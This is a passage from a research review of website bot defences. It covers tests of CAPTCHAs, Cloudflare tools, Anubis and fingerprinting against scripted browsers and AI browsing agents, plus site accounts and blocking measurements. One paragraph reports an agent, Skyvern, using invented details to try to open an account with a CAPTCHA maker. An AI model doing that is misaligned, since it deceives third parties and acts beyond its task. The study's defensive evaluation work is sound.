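Most sites use several controls. A site might check a visitor's IP address and headers first, then set a puzzle, and then watch how the visitor moves from page to page. An extra layer helps only if it stops bots that the other layers let through, so testing each control separately cannot show how well they work together.

### Twelve tools and ten websites

Fayolle and colleagues published the fullest public test of combined defences in June 2026. They built ten versions of a small honeysite with a clock and a form. One version had no defences, seven tested controls separately, and two combined several controls.

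Between 28 January and 24 February, the researchers sent 12 tools to these sites: three plain HTTP programs, three scripted browsers and six browsing agents. They ran most of the agents in more than one set-up by changing the language model, switching on a stealth mode or moving the browser from a local machine to the cloud, which made 16 agent set-ups in total. They also visited the sites 40 times themselves as a human comparison.

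The researchers started 1,449 visits and analysed 1,383. Of the other 66, Cloudflare stopped 61 before they reached the researchers' servers, three timed out, and two had no matching network records.

The open-source combination consisted of robots.txt, a filter on user agents, Anubis and a CAPTCHA called Prosopo. The Cloudflare combination used robots.txt and a user-agent filter with three of Cloudflare's free products. Turnstile examines the browser in the background and may ask the visitor to click a box. Bot Fight Mode gives suspicious visitors a costly calculation, and Block AI Bots refuses known AI crawlers. The table shows how many set-ups got through each defence:

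| Defence | Plain HTTP programs (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | Browsing agents (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| User-agent filter | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Anubis | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Open-source combination | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cloudflare combination | 0 | 0 | 10 |

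The researchers themselves got through every defence. Both combinations stopped all the plain HTTP programs and scripted browsers, so they differed only in how they handled the agents.

The open-source combination did better, but only because it included the Prosopo CAPTCHA, which stopped exactly the same set-ups on its own. Robots.txt, the user-agent filter and Anubis did not stop any agents.

The layers in the Cloudflare combination overlapped less. Turnstile alone stopped two agent set-ups, while Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots stopped three others. Together they stopped all five, plus one that had passed each control separately. Ten set-ups, from five of the six agents, still got through.

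#### The agents that passed everything

Two agents passed every defence in at least one set-up. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, did so with both models the researchers tried, and Claude's Chrome extension did so with the model Sonnet 4.5.

With another model, Opus 4.5, the Chrome extension failed only when it met the Prosopo CAPTCHA. It found the right place on the page but did not complete the click. OpenClaw passed the same CAPTCHA with Opus 4.5, so the model could evidently understand the task. In 20 attempts, the Chrome extension declined to solve the CAPTCHA, citing safety guidelines, and Fayolle and colleagues counted these refusals as blocks. Part of the CAPTCHA's success therefore depended on the agent developer's policy.

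Skyvern timed out at the same CAPTCHA. It sometimes reloaded the page in an endless loop, and sometimes used invented details to try to open an account with the CAPTCHA's maker.

#### Stealth modes and trusted addresses

The agents' stealth modes often made them easier to detect. All four stealth set-ups failed reCAPTCHA v3, although the ordinary versions of the same agents passed. Browser-Use's stealth mode connected from data centres, and a reputation service had flagged 98% of its addresses as abusive, compared with 2% for the agent's ordinary cloud version. However, one stealth set-up passed the Cloudflare combination, which the ordinary version of that agent failed.

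Surprisingly, all three plain HTTP programs got past Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots while using their real names. Fayolle and colleagues found that Bot Fight Mode blocked only traffic from known data centres. Their traffic came from university addresses, which probably had a good reputation, so the same programs might well have been blocked if run from a rented server.

### How much each layer adds

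Fayolle and colleagues also tested how well a website could recognise each tool from the traces it left. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the tool or a human visitor from a single visit, without any record of typing or mouse movement.

They left out the plain HTTP programs, which provide no browser attributes, and had 1,370 visits to work with. They trained the classifier on 80% of these and tested it on the rest, then repeated the process with new random splits, ten times in all. The last column converts the average accuracy into mistakes per test:

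| Information used | Accuracy | Mistakes in 274 test visits |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.596 | 111 |
| TLS fingerprint | 0.454 | 150 |
| Network address and TLS fingerprint | 0.806 | 53 |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.931 | 19 |
| All layers | 0.993 | 2 |

Network addresses could not distinguish the tools that ran on the researchers' own machines, because those tools shared the same connections. TLS fingerprints could not separate several of them either, because they controlled the same version of Chrome. Together, the two layers identified every cloud agent. Browser-Use's ordinary and stealth cloud modes, for example, had the same TLS fingerprint but connected through different networks. A site could therefore, in principle, recognise such agents at their first request.

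Browser attributes were the most informative layer, with a score of 0.931. The only confusion was between Browser-Use's two cloud modes, which few sites would need to tell apart. Adding the network layers resolved most of that confusion and raised the score to 0.993, but a site that only wants to separate agents from people would gain less than this increase from combining all three layers.

### Why recognisable bots still get in

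Every tool left traces that the classifier could recognise, yet some tools passed every control. One reason is that the classifier, like FP-Agent, was trained on the same tools it was tested on. A commercial detector has to classify unfamiliar software, on sites where wrongly blocking a visitor could lose a customer.

Many controls also do not try to identify the visitor's software. Prosopo admits a visitor who completes its task, and Anubis admits a browser that completes the calculation. ChatGPT Agent is the clearest example. It signs its requests, so a site can recognise it without fingerprinting, but it still passed the open-source combination because none of those controls acted on the signature.

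A site could use the fingerprint to decide which visitors get a CAPTCHA, a lower rate limit or a refusal. Fayolle and colleagues recommend combining fingerprints with challenges that require more than reasoning about a prompt. However, they ran their classifier only on recorded visits, so its effect as a control on a live site is untested.

### How far the results carry

The near-perfect score depends on the training and test visits coming from the same set-ups. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Fayolle and colleagues ran the local agents on the same two Linux machines they used for their own browsing, so the classifier could not tell those agents from people by the computer alone.

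Other accidental differences may have remained. The collected attributes included battery state and browser storage use, which change over time, so the classifier might have told groups of visits apart by when they took place as well as by what made them. Browser attributes could not separate three agents on one Mac in Wang and colleagues' study, so it is unclear how reliably a site can recognise a local agent from those attributes alone.

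The study has little evidence from human visitors. By the calculation applied earlier to Wang and colleagues' test, 40 human visits without a mistake would still allow a false-positive rate of about 7%. The visits were also not independent, because the researchers made them, using Chrome or Firefox on two computers. There is no evidence about phones, Windows, Safari or assistive technology.

The researchers also left their sites open to uninvited visitors from January to May. They ran the classifier on this traffic and found no clear match with any of the agents. They had expected this, because most of the visitors were search crawlers, AI crawlers and security scanners that did not run JavaScript. The classifier's accuracy therefore remains unconfirmed on traffic the researchers did not generate.

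The pass-or-fail results cover agents and free or open-source defences in their default settings, and do not show how often each set-up got through. Newer models have replaced those tested, and Cloudflare and Anubis have both changed their products, so individual results are probably out of date. The finding about overlapping layers should hold for longer because it depends on what each defence checks. For example, Anubis and a cookie check both stop programs that lack a browser, so using both adds little against an agent that has one.

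### Detection tuned to one site

The controls in that test apply much the same standard to every website. Cloudflare's *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (2025) instead describes a layer that compares visitors with the normal traffic of the site they are on. A request may be unusual for a particular shop even if it looks ordinary among the trillions Cloudflare handles.

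The system first builds a baseline for each site and keeps updating it. The baseline covers the usual routes through the pages and allows for seasonal changes and surges from marketing campaigns. Cloudflare does not use one customer's data to train another's model.

The system then checks for departures from the baseline. Shoppers browse categories, open a few products and sometimes add one to the cart. A visitor that opens every product page in alphabetical order, at a steady pace and without adding anything to the cart, is probably copying the catalogue. On a news site, the warning sign might be opening thousands of articles a minute. The models analyse the pattern of access and do not need the content of the pages.

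Finally, the system labels the suspicious requests, and the site owner can challenge, slow or block them. Cloudflare also planned to feed the results into the general bot score it gives each request, so that customers' existing rules would reflect them.

Cloudflare tried the scraping detector with a group of early customers. In 24 hours, the detector flagged 138 million requests on five sites. Across the trial, Cloudflare's existing bot score would have missed 34% of the flagged requests. If the same share held on those five sites, the detector flagged about 47 million requests in a day that the bot score would have missed.

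These are Cloudflare's own results, and they count everything the system flagged, whether correctly or not. Cloudflare gives no false-positive rate, so the extra 34% could include people with unusual habits, such as a researcher who reads every page of an archive in order. The five sites may also have had far more scraping than most, since customers with a serious bot problem have the most reason to join such a trial.

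The method needs enough requests to form a pattern, so it is better suited to a visitor that works through a catalogue in one session than to a single page request from an unfamiliar address. Cloudflare assesses the addresses themselves using data from across its network. In one week it linked 11 billion requests to residential or commercial proxies, partly from technical details that browsers reveal when they pass its challenges.

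### Accounts from individual sites

Local News Matters, a Californian news site run by the Bay City News Foundation, first asked AI bots to stay out. Nakashima (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, that the bots ignored the request and that the newsroom then found a way to block them.

The newsroom first had to find a way to measure the problem. Bay City News Labs, its technology project, explains that the site's Google Analytics records only visitors that trigger JavaScript, so it misses scrapers that collect only the HTML. The team planned to count traffic at the hosting level instead, and to set rules with Cloudflare and the publishing platform Newspack for which bots to admit. If a site's analytics never recorded the scrapers, the site cannot use that data to judge whether a block has worked.

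The team also measured how often people clicked through to the site. In July, the rate was 0.7% from AI chatbots' summaries, compared with 1.2% for appearances in Google search, so a block could lose the site a few readers. This is a newsroom's account of its own site, and it cannot tell from a count of blocked bots how many disguised ones remain.

PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a year of fighting scrapers on a 1.5-million-page database of charitable donors. In one week of August, the server recorded 214 page loads by bots for every one by a person. On its worst reported day, the site received 3.6 million requests from Chinese bots, an average of about 42 a second.

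Visitors solved only 0.24% of the CAPTCHAs that PatronView gave them, and the owner concludes that the bots "don't even try", but Sivakorn and Gottlieb's solver passed most of its reCAPTCHA sessions. Both results can be right, because researchers test what a capable tool can do, while a site's logs record the tools that operators use. Most bulk scrapers may still be simple enough for a puzzle to stop. However, the solve rate doesn't distinguish bots from people who give up on the puzzle.

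Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *News UK finds one in five website visits came from bots* that bots made up about 20% of traffic to the publisher of The Times and The Sun over six months. The company blocked 6% of all traffic as malicious. The other 14% presumably included search crawlers, which newspapers want, and other bots that the company recognised but chose to admit.

### How often sites block automated browsers

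In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) measured blocking across the 10,000 most popular websites. They visited each home page four times from a data centre in Nuremberg between 27 February and 2 March 2026, using automated Chromium and Firefox browsers, each with and without a visible window. They did not try to hide the automation.

Headless Chromium was refused on 15.2% of the sites, and the other three browsers on 6.8–7.2%. These shares understate the refusal rate because they count addresses that did not work at all, which were more than a fifth of the total. Among visits that ended in a page or a refusal, headless Chromium was refused about 21% of the time and the others about 10%.

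Headless Chromium identifies itself in its request headers. A follow-up experiment found that the headers alone explained 75% of the refusals that only this browser received. The remaining quarter of the sites evidently used other signals as well.

The researchers examined the error pages and compared the four browsers to check whether bot detection had caused the refusals. They attributed the refusals to bot detection at 82% of the 1,554 sites that had any. At 59% of the sites, the response showed signs of a known security product, and another 23% refused some browsers but not others. The remaining 18% refused every browser that reached them, perhaps because of the country or data centre the visits came from.

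Refusals depended far more on which company delivered the website than on the site's popularity. Of the sites on Cloudflare's network, 37% refused at least one browser, compared with 26% on Akamai's, 16% on Amazon's and 5% on Google's. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for its free plans. For many sites, the provider's default settings probably explain a refusal better than any decision by the owner.

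The study also found that many sites look for bots without blocking them. Of the 7,944 sites the researchers could examine, 46% ran scripts that checked for at least one sign whose only use is to detect automation, several times the share that refused an ordinary automated browser. Some sites may collect the information for statistics, and others may be preparing to block bots later.

Liu and colleagues found popular sites blocking AI crawlers by name in late 2024, but only 2% of those sites had matching restrictions in robots.txt, so the file usually gave no indication that a crawler would be blocked. Chen and colleagues measured higher refusal rates in October 2026, which suggests that blocking by name has become more common, though the two studies' methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

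#### Beyond the home page

Tests that stop at the home page miss much of the blocking. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, sent crawlers to up to ten pages on each of 2,000 popular sites between July and October 2026. They compared four scripted browsers with two browsing agents, which they ran with and without residential proxies, and recorded how often sites denied the requested page.

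Denial rates on the first page ranged from 5.3% to 8.1%, with little difference between the scripted browsers and the agents. A larger difference appeared on later pages. Among sites where every crawler reached at least six pages, a standard scripted Chromium browser was denied on 0.2% of first pages and 10.4% of the next five, while the two agents had no such rise.

The websites apparently responded to technical traces of the automation software, and seldom to how the visitor moved. Adding simulated mouse movements to the standard browser made almost no difference. Like the agent, a scripted browser with software designed to avoid detection was rarely denied access to later pages, even though no language model was directing it. An agent's humanlike choices therefore do not seem to explain why it gets through more easily.

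Refusals were again concentrated on Cloudflare's network, where sites refused the standard browser on 21.6% of later pages, compared with 4.3% elsewhere. Hidden bot checks predicted refusals poorly. They appeared on 17–24% of the agents' pages, more often than on the scripted browsers' pages, but sites rarely refused the agents.

The agents ran on one small open model, and the researchers designed them to measure advertising trackers, not to copy content quickly. The crawls were also weeks or months apart. A bulk scraper that requested pages much faster might have met many more refusals.

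### Who else gets refused

Sakib and colleagues also recorded 26 people browsing some of the same sites. The sites refused them on 3.0% of first pages, close to the agents' 3.5%, but on at most 0.4% of later pages. The participants had cleared their browsing data, which may have made them look less familiar than returning readers. The sample is small, and the figures may understate how often sites refuse people in general, because the researchers chose sites that one of their agents had already managed to read.

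Researchers who study the web also lose access to some sites. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 papers based on automated browsing and found that 83% did not mention blocking. Because refusals cluster on certain networks, the missing sites are not a random sample. A study of privacy or security could draw conclusions about the whole web while leaving out many of Cloudflare's customers.

Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) describes how news publishers have also deliberately restricted the Internet Archive's access because they fear AI companies will collect articles from its copies.

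### The defences compared

The table summarises the evidence on each type of defence. A rating of "strong" means that controlled tests or several independent measurements support the claims in the second and third columns.

| Defence | What it stops | What passes it | Strength of the evidence | Cost to human visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Crawlers whose operators choose to obey | Crawlers whose operators ignore it | Strong | None directly |
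| Refusing bots by name | Bots that identify themselves | Disguised bots, and crawlers missing from the list, a gap that Liu and colleagues found | Strong | Almost none |
| Address blocklists | Traffic from known data centres | Much of the traffic relayed through homes | Strong for data centres, mixed for homes | Households that share or inherit a flagged address |
| Rate limits per address | Heavy use of a few addresses | Requests spread over many addresses | Strong in principle, with few field trials | Refusals for people who share an address |
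| Timing of relayed connections | Many residential proxies | Agents on their users' own connections | Good in tests, little from public sites | Low in tests, uncertain on mobile networks |
| TLS fingerprints | Plain HTTP programs posing as browsers | Programs that run a real browser | Good | Errors with new or rare browsers |
| Browser fingerprints | Known cloud agents, and bots with contradictory attributes | Many agents in their users' own browsers | Good for known tools, weak for new ones | Errors with privacy browsers and VPNs |
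| Cookie checks | Programs that do not keep cookies | Any ordinary browser, whoever controls it | Strong | Trouble for people who block cookies |
| Behaviour checks | Ordinary agents that fill in forms | Scrapers that only read pages | Strong in laboratories, little from public sites | Unknown for people who use assistive technology |
| CAPTCHAs | Simple programs and many agents | Purpose-built solvers and some agents | Strong | Lost time, and barriers for disabled people |
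| Proof of work | Programs that cannot run JavaScript | Tools that run a modern browser | Strong in tests; operators' accounts of reduced load | Waiting on slow devices |
| Hidden links and mazes | Programs that follow links indiscriminately | Scrapers that never follow the decoy links | Weak, with no published figures on time or pages saved | Small if screen readers cannot reach the links |
| Pages altered for machines | Scrapers that read a page's code | Possibly experts who adapt their tools | Good, but from the designers' own tests | Slower loading, and misleading picture descriptions |
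| Limits per account | Bulk copying through a few accounts | Agents making ordinary use of an account | Mostly reasoning | Having to register and log in |
| Signed identities | Impostors using a welcome bot's name | Disguised bots, unless another control finds them | Sound cryptography, limited use so far | None directly |
| Detection tuned to one site | Visitors with unusual routes or speed | Visits too short to form a pattern | Weak, from the vendor alone | Unknown |
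| Open-source combination | All simple tools and 12 of 16 agent set-ups | 4 agent set-ups | One controlled study, early 2026 | A CAPTCHA and a short calculation |
| Cloudflare combination | All simple tools and 6 of 16 agent set-ups | 10 agent set-ups | One controlled study, early 2026 | Usually a background check, sometimes a click |
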